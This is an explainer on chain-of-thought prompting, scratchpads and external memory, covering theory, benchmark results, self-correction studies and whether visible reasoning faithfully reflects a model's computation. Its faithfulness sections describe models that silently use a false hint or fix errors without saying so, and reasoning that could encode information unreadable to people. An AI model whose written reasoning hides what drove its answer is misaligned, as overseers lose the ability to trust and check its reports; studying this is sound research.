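# Chain-of-thought prompting and external scratchpad memory: whether they help a language model correct itself, and whether its visible reasoning is true to how it reached the answer

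## What are chain-of-thought prompting and external scratchpad memory?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write intermediate steps before its final answer. External scratchpad memory is text that a surrounding program stores outside the model, such as a note on why an earlier attempt failed, and later adds to the model's input. Researchers are interested in both because written steps might let a model find and fix its own mistakes, and because they look like a record of how it reached its answer.

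### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a sequence of tokens, known as its context, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program then picks one, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the context. The model runs again on the slightly longer text, and the loop goes on until the answer is complete. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor per token:

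p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Every factor after the first is conditioned on what the model has already written, so that text is part of the input for what it writes next.

A language model computes with two sets of numbers, its weights and its activations. The weights, often many billions of them, come out of training and stay fixed while the model answers. The network computes the activations from the context as it makes a prediction, so they differ with every text. Because the network can recompute its activations from the tokens alone, the model has no separate record of which words it wrote. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, points out that someone can therefore stop a model, edit its reasoning and restart it, and the model cannot tell the edited version from its own.

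### From scratchpads to reasoning models

The scratchpad began as a way to help language models do arithmetic. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation before producing each token, however hard the problem. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Show Your Work* that this was part of the reason large models failed at long addition. They kept the same network design but trained models to write the steps of the calculation before the result.

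For 29 + 57, the training text first records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with no carry, and finally the sum, 86. Because the carry is written in the context, the model can use it when generating later tokens and no longer has to hold it in its activations. Nye and colleagues also expected that writing down a definite digit would keep small internal errors from building up, and that a person reading the scratchpad could see where the procedure went wrong.

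Their main method needed training examples that spelled out the steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got a similar effect from the prompt alone. In ordinary few-shot prompting, a user puts a few questions and their answers before the new question, and the model continues the pattern. Wei and colleagues added worked reasoning between each question and its answer. They defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output.

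A well-known illustration of chain-of-thought prompting asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. When the prompt included an example problem with only its answer, the model answered 27. When the example also showed the reasoning, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

Both terms are still in use. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them by use, describing a scratchpad as a workspace where a model stores results for later steps, and a chain of thought as a sequence in which values appear without being managed. Both work the same way, by putting tokens in the context that any later token can depend on.

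Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the worked examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. They then called the model again, with the question, that reasoning and an opening such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" as input, and the model filled in the answer.

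Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write such text unprompted. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which produces a long chain of thought before it responds. The programmer Simon Willison described o1 and its sister models as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick. Models of this kind are usually called reasoning models, and developers usually train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and an algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

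OpenAI published little about its procedure. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the details for a first version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 responses. Each earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping its reasoning between designated tags. The algorithm then compared every response with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

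If all 16 responses keep to the format and 4 are correct, each correct response gets a value of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights to make responses like the correct ones more likely. This reward doesn't grade the steps, so a chain full of errors earns full marks if its final answer is right. The finished DeepSeek-R1 went through more training stages, in which the text of the chain did affect the reward. One reward favoured keeping the chain in a single language, and a safety reward covered the reasoning as well as the reply.

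Users of current systems often see neither the instruction nor the chain. Claude 5 and later models reason by default, but Anthropic omits the reasoning text unless a developer asks for a summary. According to its developer guide *Steering thinking*, the amount of reasoning varies by request, and developers can raise or lower it with an effort setting. OpenAI likewise chose to withhold o1's raw chain and show a model-generated summary. Such a summary may misstate the chain, and the chain may misstate what the network did.

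### Memory outside the model

A chain of thought normally serves one response. Once a session ends and its text leaves the context, the model starts the next session with the same weights and no record of the previous one. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one codebase for a week. Without memory, it rereads the same introductory file every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

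External memory fills the gap with stored text. Du writes the arrangement as a pair of equations, one for acting and one for updating the store:

a_t = π_θ(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

At step t, the model π, with weights θ, receives an input x_t, its current goals g_t and whatever the reading function R retrieves from the memory M_t. It produces an action a_t. The environment returns feedback o_t and perhaps a reward r_t. The function U then writes the outcome into memory, and may also summarise or delete older entries. In the plain form of the method, the weights θ stay fixed, so the system carries information from one attempt to the next only in M.

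A lesson is a stored note of what worked or failed in an earlier attempt. For the apples problem, it might be "Subtract what the kitchen used before adding what it bought." The note affects the model only if the reading function retrieves it into the context, where it has the same standing as an instruction that a user types. If the note is wrong, the model still computes its next tokens from it.

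### Where a correction can happen

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines self-correction as using a language model, possibly with outside tools, to refine a model's responses during inference, when the model is in use. This excludes the common practice of sampling many answers and taking a majority vote, because no answer is revised. An earlier survey, *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), also counts correction during training, which changes the model's weights and so falls outside the methods described here.

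Self-correction in the narrow sense means replacing a wrong step or answer with a right one. Re-checking is a looser term for whatever a model writes between its first candidate answer and its final one. Re-checking can correct an error, but it can also confirm one or change a right answer to a wrong one.

A model's first chance to correct itself comes within a single response. After writing "23 − 20 = 4", it may then write that the result should be 3. It cannot delete the 4, which stays in the context, so it must base later tokens on the correction rather than the mistake. This requires no outside signal, and in plain question answering the model has only the question, its weights and what it has written so far. Some systems insert feedback on intermediate steps from a tool or a second model.

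Alternatively, a program can wait for the finished answer, put it back in the context and ask for a review. Usually the model gives a response, receives feedback and then refines the response. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, call this intrinsic self-correction when the model relies only on its own capabilities. The second pass then uses the same question and the same weights, and the only new material is text the model wrote. Running the code or searching the web adds a fact that was missing. Kamoi and colleagues separate out experiments that use the correct answer as feedback, since a user who already had it would not need the model. They also warn that starting from a weak first answer makes the second look better than it should.

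A model can also correct itself on a later attempt by reading notes on the lessons from an earlier one. An evaluator has to judge the earlier attempt, because otherwise nothing shows whether the notes describe a success or a failure. The evaluator is usually external, such as a unit test (a small program that checks whether code behaves as it should) or a reward from the environment. It can also be a language model, as in some versions of the method in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which is built around notes on failed attempts. If the same model writes the answer, the verdict and the lesson, the correction is unaided, no matter how many attempts the model makes.

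### Three questions about written steps

People often assume that a helpful chain of thought also accurately describes how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and found that about 21.7% based their method or safety argument on the chain as an account of the model's computation. The figure is rough because it depends on one model's reading of excerpts. The assumption conflates three questions that need different experiments.

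Whether written steps improve the answer is a matter of accuracy, and the test is to run the same problems with and without them.

Causal dependence is how far the answer changes when someone changes the steps. The model samples its reasoning before its answer, but *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that this order does not make the reasoning the cause, so testing for dependence requires an intervention. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes a chain e₁, e₂, e₃, where e₁ is the prompt, e₂ the intermediate step and e₃ the result. Checking that all three agree is only observation. A stronger test replaces e₂ with a value that does not fit e₁ and checks whether e₃ follows from the new value. In the apples example, an experimenter changes "23 − 20 = 3" to "23 − 20 = 5" and lets the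 model continue. If the model answers 11, it used the written step; if it answers 9, it got the number some other way, perhaps by going back to the question.

Deleting reasoning steps can give a different result from corrupting them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its chain from whether a wrong chain constrains what comes after. For example, a model might answer 9 with no steps but 11 after a false one. Deletion can also mislead when two steps carry the same information, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged and makes real reasoning look unnecessary.

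A model's answers can also depend on its chain of thought even when the chain barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service examination, Lanham and colleagues found that the chain raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did in six of the other seven tasks.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and warn that human judges can assess only plausibility. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a case where it fails.

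A model's answer can depend on its chain of thought even when the chain poorly explains how the model reached that answer. Barez and colleagues imagine a model working out the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, given a prompt with the false hint that the sides add up to 32. The model copies the 32 into its last step, gives it as the answer and never mentions the hint. Changing that step might well change the answer, but a reader would not learn that the 32 came from the hint. Conversely, a model might settle on its answer from the question alone and then write steps that match what it did, which is why Lanham and colleagues say that reasoning produced after the fact is not necessarily unfaithful.

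Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain. Its steps must be causally relevant, so that negating one would affect the answer. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning, meaning that the stated steps are the real grounds for it, which is a stricter sense than the one above. The chain must be complete, disclosing the critical causes but not necessarily every internal computation. It must also be sound, or correct by the standards of good reasoning. Barez and colleagues concede that this last condition is not strict, and it fits awkwardly with the others because a faithful account of a model's bad reasoning has to include the bad reasoning.

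In another of the paper's examples, a model corrects an error without saying so. It miscalculates a triangle's long side as 16 cm, then later uses the right value, 13, when it adds up the sides. Its final answer is correct, but anyone who followed the written steps would have got a different number. The written reasoning would have shown the correction if the model had noted that 16 was a mistake.

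## Why does writing out steps change the answer?

A transformer handles all the positions in its context in parallel, one layer at a time. A longer question therefore gets more computation in total, but the number of layers still limits how many operations can build on one another. Writing a token gets round that limit because the first layer can read the last layer's result on the next run. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) say that writing out steps raises the network's "effective depth" in proportion to the length of the chain.

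### Adding two numbers

Take 2,847 + 1,596. A person works from right to left and notes each carry:

- Units: 7 + 6 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1.
- Tens: 4 + 9 + 1 = 14, so write 4 and carry 1.
- Hundreds: 8 + 5 + 1 = 14, so write 4 and carry 1.
- Thousands: 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

The sum is 4,443. A model that answers at once has to write these digits in the opposite order, starting with the thousands. The thousands column alone gives 2 + 1 = 3, which is wrong because the hundreds column adds a carry. Here the model could find that carry from the hundreds column alone, since 8 + 5 is more than 9 with or without a carry from the tens.

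Other sums have no such shortcut. For example, 2,447 + 1,552 is 3,999, but 2,447 + 1,553 is 4,000. The tens and the hundreds each add up to 9, so a carry from the units passes through both columns and changes the first digit of the answer. Finding that digit requires working out the carries from the units up. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that language models look only one digit ahead when they add. Such a model could get the first digit of 4,443 right but would have no basis for choosing between 3 and 4 as the first digit of 4,000.

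Once the carries are in the context, each new digit depends only on two digits of the question and one carry. This also makes addition easier to learn. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) took models that could add numbers of a given length and counted the extra examples they needed to handle one more digit. As the numbers got longer, this count stayed roughly the same for models that wrote the answer backwards or used a scratchpad, but kept rising for models that wrote the answer in the normal order.

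Even so, a model that writes digits in a convenient order may not learn the schoolbook method. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers and tracked the errors in each digit during training. The models learned the digits in a different order than a person would, even when they wrote the output in reverse.

### A sum over possible chains

A model could write many different chains for the same question, and its chance of giving a particular answer is an average over all of them:

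p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y an answer and z a chain of thought. The term p(z | x) is the probability that the model writes exactly the chain z, which is a product of token probabilities. The term p(y | x, z) is the probability that the model gives the answer y with z in its context. The symbol Σ_z adds the product of these two terms over every chain the model could write, including those with mistakes.

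Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model tracks the carries correctly in 80% of its chains and then gives the right answer 98% of the time. In the other 20%, it drops a carry and gives the right answer 5% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.05, or about 79%. Writing out the steps therefore helps a lot if the model gets 50% when it answers at once, but makes it worse if it gets 95% that way. A single run samples one chain, but a program can sample several and take a vote on the answer.

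*When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) studies this trade-off by treating reasoning as a Markov chain, where the next state depends only on the current one. It finds that written steps help when every step follows the same local rule, as in column addition, because each step then adds evidence about that rule. It also notes that faulty steps can make a model do worse than answering directly, despite the extra computation.

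### What a transformer can compute with and without steps

Theorists have worked out which problems a transformer could solve with the best possible weights by comparing it with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, if the number of gates grows only polynomially with input length and some gates can take a majority vote. The class NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

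According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. Feng and colleagues applied this to arithmetic expressions with brackets, using whole numbers modulo a prime so that each number is a single token. They assumed that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ and that the network stores each internal value in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. They proved that, for any fixed depth and any polynomial limit on width, there is a length beyond which no such transformer can answer every expression directly.

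If it writes out steps, a transformer with five layers, five attention heads per layer and a fixed width can evaluate expressions of any length, though the magnitude of its weights may grow polynomially with that length. Each line of the chain carries out one operation and copies the rest. Ignoring the prime modulus, 7 × (2 + 3) − 4 becomes 7 × 5 − 4, then 35 − 4, then 31. Feng and colleagues proved similar results for systems of linear equations and for many problems that dynamic programming solves by building on the answers to smaller subproblems.

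Long addition doesn't need a chain in this strict sense. Li and colleagues point out that adding many whole numbers at once is in TC⁰, because a circuit can work out the carries in parallel. Addition shows why written steps are convenient, but the proofs that they are necessary rely on problems that are hard to parallelize in this way.

The number of steps matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, counted steps as a function of the input length n, and Li and colleagues did the same for networks that compute with less precise numbers.

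| Written steps | Merrill and Sabharwal: about log n bits per number | Li and colleagues: a fixed number of bits per number |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with about log n memory | Still only problems in AC⁰ |
| About n | All regular languages, and nothing beyond context-sensitive languages | Everything a circuit with about n gates can compute |
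| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Exactly P/poly, the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve |

Regular languages are the patterns a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one pass from left to right. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that writing out steps lets a transformer recognise these patterns and do more, but they assumed an idealised form of attention that shares its weight equally among the positions it selects. They also barred each position from attending to itself and slightly generalised the network's normalisation step. Their upper limits on what a transformer can do with steps hold without these assumptions.

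Li and colleagues built a transformer that computes one gate of a circuit per written token, looking up the gate's two inputs among the earlier tokens. They allowed different weights for each input length, so their last row has P/poly where Merrill and Sabharwal have P.

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because it allows few possible chains. If each step is a 0 or a 1, then log₂ n steps give only n chains. A circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one the transformer would have written. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem for which so few steps would help.

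Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that, for any reasonable step budget of at least n, extra steps make some further problem solvable, under assumptions close to those of Merrill and Sabharwal. For instance, raising the budget from n to n^1.01 is enough. However, all these theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so we can't use them to predict whether a particular model will fail on a four-digit sum.

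### Why the right weights may never be learned

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover how a model generalises from examples, so they also trained small transformers on a million examples per task. Three-layer models trained on worked steps were nearly perfect on all four tasks, while those trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%.

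Feng and colleagues then trained a model on expressions with up to 15 operators, and it still did well on expressions with 16 to 18. They took this as a sign that it had partly learned the method. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) describes the result as a leap of only three operators. The construction in the proof works at any length, so the experiment showed much less than the theorem allows.

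Worked examples also give a model more to learn from during training, which could explain the gain without depth. Li and colleagues tested this by having models apply a long series of shuffles to five objects. Some models received the intermediate arrangements as extra training targets but couldn't write them down and read them back. Models that could did far better, especially those with few layers. Models without a chain mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions.

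Writing out steps can make a model less accurate when it has had little training data, because a long trace gives it many chances to make a mistake. When Nye and colleagues trained a model on only 374 human-written Python problems, it predicted a program's output correctly 10% of the time when answering directly and 5% when it first wrote out what each line did.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

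In 2021, Nye and colleagues found that a scratchpad clearly helped once they had enough data or a simple enough task. A model with 137 billion parameters, shown four examples, evaluated 8.8% of polynomials correctly without a scratchpad and 20.1% with one. A smaller model trained on the task scored 31.8% without a scratchpad and 50.7% with one. They also trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. The models without a scratchpad failed completely, while among those with one, larger models did better.

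In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported even larger gains on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, but only for very large models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) found large gains in models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two papers used different prompts, so their results are only roughly comparable.

| GSM8K accuracy | Year of report | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
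|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, 6.7 billion parameters | 2022 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 2022 | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 2022 | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2026 | 9% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 2026 | 20% | 90% |

Wei and colleagues observed that the small models of 2022 wrote fluent but illogical chains. In the formula above, their p(z | x) gave too much weight to bad chains. Small models now write much better chains, but Llama and Qwen are still weak when they have to answer these problems directly.

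Across the 25 tasks in the 2026 comparison, writing out steps raised average accuracy from 46% to 69% for Llama and from 52% to 77% for Qwen. On multi-step arithmetic, Llama went from 0% to 66% and Qwen from 2% to 89%. But with steps, both models did worse at recommending films and at spotting a humorous change to a name, and Qwen also did worse at judging causes. These tasks involve little calculation, so writing out steps produces few useful intermediate results.

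Wei and colleagues had also seen scores fall with a chain of thought. GPT-3's score fell from 90.9% to 88.8% on the easiest one-step maths problems and from 79.5% to 73.5% on a set of commonsense questions.

Models trained to reason at length also do better on some tasks and worse on others. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B on character-level tasks, such as recognising a palindrome, with its reasoning mode on and off. With one example in the prompt, the model scored 81.9% with reasoning and 89.9% without. *SyntaxBench* attributes the drop to reasoning chains that vary the output format on tasks the model can already do. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models beat ordinary instruction-following models on four of six benchmarks but lost on LogiQA2, which the paper classes as a pattern-matching task. This evidence is less direct because the two groups of models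 differ in their training as well as in how much they write.

Writing out steps also seems to help little with perception. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) compared direct answers with chains of thought on tasks that combine images and text. When the task was mainly to perceive what was in the image, writing out steps made little difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because the extra steps were a distraction.

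On some social reasoning tasks, writing out steps works less well as the problems get harder. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. More reasoning made no significant difference on two simpler benchmarks and hurt performance on complex questions. Extra steps expand what a model can compute, but the model can also use them to continue a bad line of reasoning.

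### Do the steps have to mean anything?

If written steps help only by giving the network more computation, then meaningless text should help as well. Wei and colleagues tested this in 2022 by having models write a row of dots before the answer. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, scored 6.5% on GSM8K with direct answers, 6.4% with dots and 14.3% with a chain of thought. It scored 6.1% when it wrote its reasoning after the answer, so prompting it to explain helped only when the steps came first and it could use them to answer.

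Dots can still help on some problems. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small transformer on a task called 3SUM. Given a list of digit pairs, the model must decide whether any three add up to zero in both positions, counting only the last digit of each total. For 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10 in each position. The model reached 100% accuracy when it wrote dots before answering and failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. On a related task it reached 94% with dots.

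The dots work because the network computes a separate set of activations at each dot, all in parallel. One dot's activations can hold the sum of 22 and 13, another's the sum of 05 and 75, and so on for every pair. A later layer then checks whether any third entry brings one of these sums to zero.

But since every dot is the same, the model can't use it to record a result for the next calculation to use. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with a polynomial number of dots therefore stays inside TC⁰, unlike one with a long enough chain of thought. They also found it hard to teach models to use the dots. Models learned only from training examples whose written steps could be done in parallel, and not from ordinary chains, in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

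Filler didn't help language models at the time on common benchmarks, but it does help some newer ones. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with dots or counting numbers placed between the question and the answer. On two-step questions about the position of a letter, DeepSeek improved from 61% to 70%. On a task that required recalling two facts and adding them, Kimi improved from 27.3% to 35.6% with 50 counting tokens. Filler before the question did not help, as expected, because the network can't use those positions to work on a question that comes later. The gains from filler are much smaller than the GSM8K gains from a written chain.

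Researchers have also tested steps that are written in words but wrong. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) put worked examples with illogical reasoning in the prompt. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of hard tasks, models did almost as well with these as with valid examples, and better than with examples that gave only answers. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) likewise found that scores for ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely changed when the worked examples were invalid.

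The content of the examples still matters in some ways. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), examples with invalid reasoning reduced an OpenAI model's performance only slightly, but its performance on GSM8K dropped sharply when the examples were irrelevant to the question or incoherently worded.

These experiments are better evidence about prompting than about the chain itself. The errors are in the worked examples given to the model, and a model that learned arithmetic in training can copy a bad example's layout while getting its own steps right. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* concludes that the examples mostly show the model what format to use. They change which chains the model is likely to write, but it still writes a new chain for the new question.

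Errors in the training data are a harder test of the idea, because the model learns to write steps from that data. Feng and colleagues damaged 30% of their arithmetic examples by leaving out a step and corrupting a token, and a three-layer model still scored above 95%. The model tolerated this noise, but most of the examples were intact, so it could still learn the correct rule.

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), some models learned only from mazes and their solutions, while others also saw a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. The trace lists the squares the algorithm considers and their estimated costs, so a program can check whether a model's trace is a valid search as well as whether its path is correct. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) points out that even models trained on correct traces don't reliably write valid ones. It suggests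 that the gain from training on traces may come from a consistent pattern in the data rather than from what the tokens mean.

The theorems are partly consistent with that view. Identical dots are not enough to solve a problem outside TC⁰, so the written tokens have to carry information about the particular problem. But that information could be in any code the network can read back, including one that makes no sense to a person or looks like an explanation of something else.

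## Does a model that writes "wait" correct itself?

The best-known evidence that reasoning models correct themselves is an excerpt DeepSeek published in January 2025 from the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. An intermediate version of the model squared both sides twice and reached an equation in x⁴. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. DeepSeek's researchers presented this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink its approach without being taught to.

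The excerpt is weak evidence that the model corrected itself, because the algebra before the "wait" contains no mistake, the model starts again with the same first step, and the excerpt ends before the answer. But many people took passages like it to mean that reasoning models can find and fix their own errors.

### How one word changes what follows

In ordinary writing, "wait" often comes before the writer reconsiders something, so a model with the word in its context is more likely to check its work or try an alternative. This is true whether the word appeared because the network's activations reflected a mistake, because the sampling program drew an unlikely token, or because a researcher inserted it. A model that has written "23 − 20 = 3. Wait," will probably redo the subtraction, even though the answer is correct.

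Whether the second look pays off depends on how many answers were already right. Let a be the share of answers that are right before re-checking, c the share of wrong answers that it corrects, and b the share of right answers that it spoils:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × b

Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right, and re-checking corrects 20% of its wrong answers but changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. Re-checking then raises its accuracy by 0.1 × 0.20 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.002, or only 0.2 percentage points.

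*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why written doubt might help. A model's activations may hold information about an error, the paper argues, but that information can't influence later tokens until the model puts it into words. This claim is too strong, because models that compute with rows of dots pass information to later tokens without words.

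They also prove an upper bound on how many steps a model needs to become more certain by expressing doubt. Let H₀ be the model's initial uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy. If each expression of doubt lowers it by at least δ, and the model writes one with probability at least ρ at every step, then the expected number of steps to reach a low level η is at most (H₀ − η) / (ρδ). If the model starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, the target is 0.1 bits, and it expresses doubt once per 50 tokens on average, lowering its uncertainty by 0.05 bits each time, the bound is 1,900 tokens. But the proof assumes that expressing doubt reduces uncertainty, which is much of what needs to be shown, and even if it does, the model can become certain of a wrong answer.

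### Re-checking after a first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often re-checking changes an answer. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of maths problems. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read each chain of thought line by line and marked every line that answered the question or came within one trivial step of doing so. They told it not to judge whether the answer was correct. Four people checked 426 of these candidate answers and accepted about 94%.

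Kang and colleagues treated the text between one candidate answer and the next as a piece of re-checking, and sorted the pieces into five types:

- a right answer stays right;
- a wrong answer stays the same;
- a wrong answer becomes right;
- a wrong answer becomes a different wrong answer;
- a right answer becomes wrong.

In over 90% of cases, which Kang and colleagues call confirmatory, the answer stayed the same, whether it was right or wrong. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2% of cases.

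The 90% figure overstates how often the models checked their work and found nothing to change. The extracting model recorded an answer every time it appeared, so a chain with "the answer is 5" followed by the same 5 in a box counts as one confirmatory re-check. In addition, most first answers were right, so the models had few to correct.

Comparing the first candidate with the final answer avoids counting repeats. On this measure, re-checking raised each model's average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Kang and colleagues say that it used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, though the averages in their appendix work out at 15.0% to 40.6%. The gain also varied a lot with the problems. Averaging their results over the eight models gives these figures:

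| Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Share of first errors fixed, net |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| Math500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |

Math500 is the easiest of the five sets, and the two AIME sets, from an American school competition, are among the hardest. Re-checking removed about two-fifths of the first errors on Math500 but almost none on AIME 2024. One plausible reason is that errors on easy problems tend to be slips, which a model can fix by redoing the step, whereas on a hard problem it may only repeat a method that doesn't work. Some of the apparent corrections could also be extraction errors, where the model's first answer was misread and its final one was read properly.

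Kang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B without the re-checking, using a small detector to end its reasoning as soon as a candidate answer appeared. This saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The loss of 3.8 points is close to the 3.5 points that this model gained between its first and final answers. The two methods agree less well on individual problem sets. On AIME 2024, stopping early lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, although re-checking had seemed to add only 0.4. This may be because the detector sometimes stopped the model before it had a real answer.

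None of this covers corrections a model makes before its first candidate answer. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 12,254 tokens before its first candidate and 3,705 after it. Kang and colleagues counted everything before the first candidate as the first try, even if the model found a contradiction and switched methods. Their results are good evidence that models seldom overturn a finished answer, but a correct first answer may depend on earlier corrections.

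### What models learn from chains full of re-checking

Models improve when they train on chains full of re-checking, which is odd if re-checking rarely changes an answer. Kang and colleagues took correct responses in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and made six versions of the data by cutting the chains off at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each version. Every version had 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest chains had about half as many questions as the one with the shortest.

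Models trained on the longest chains of thought from Qwen3-8B were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and re-checking for only 0.3. With chains from DeepSeek-R1, the total gain was 3.8 points, of which re-checking contributed 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that long chains help a model get new problems right the first time by showing it several ways to solve the same problem.

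They then tried to teach correction directly. For about 6,000 problems, they had one response that turned a wrong answer into a right one and another whose candidate answers were all right. They trained models on different mixtures of the two, from no corrective responses to only corrective ones. When one of these models gave a wrong candidate answer, its next candidate was right between 3.6% and 5.9% of the time, and more corrective examples didn't raise that rate.

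Kang and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the model with 7 billion parameters and by 4.6 points in the one with 32 billion. The contribution from re-checking rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

### Changes of approach and wrong answers

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach anywhere in the chain, including before the first answer. To count as a shift, a chain needed both an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "this fails because", and a real revision of the plan, such as giving up on completing the square and factoring instead. GPT-4o made the judgements. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 test examples, although pairs of humans agreed with each other only about 70% of the time.

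They reserved the term "aha moment" for something narrower, which they defined by comparing saved versions of a model from different points in its training. A version has an aha moment on a problem if it meets three conditions:

- every earlier version nearly always failed the problem;
- earlier versions rarely shifted while working on it;
- this version is right more often in responses with a shift than in its responses overall, by more than a set margin.

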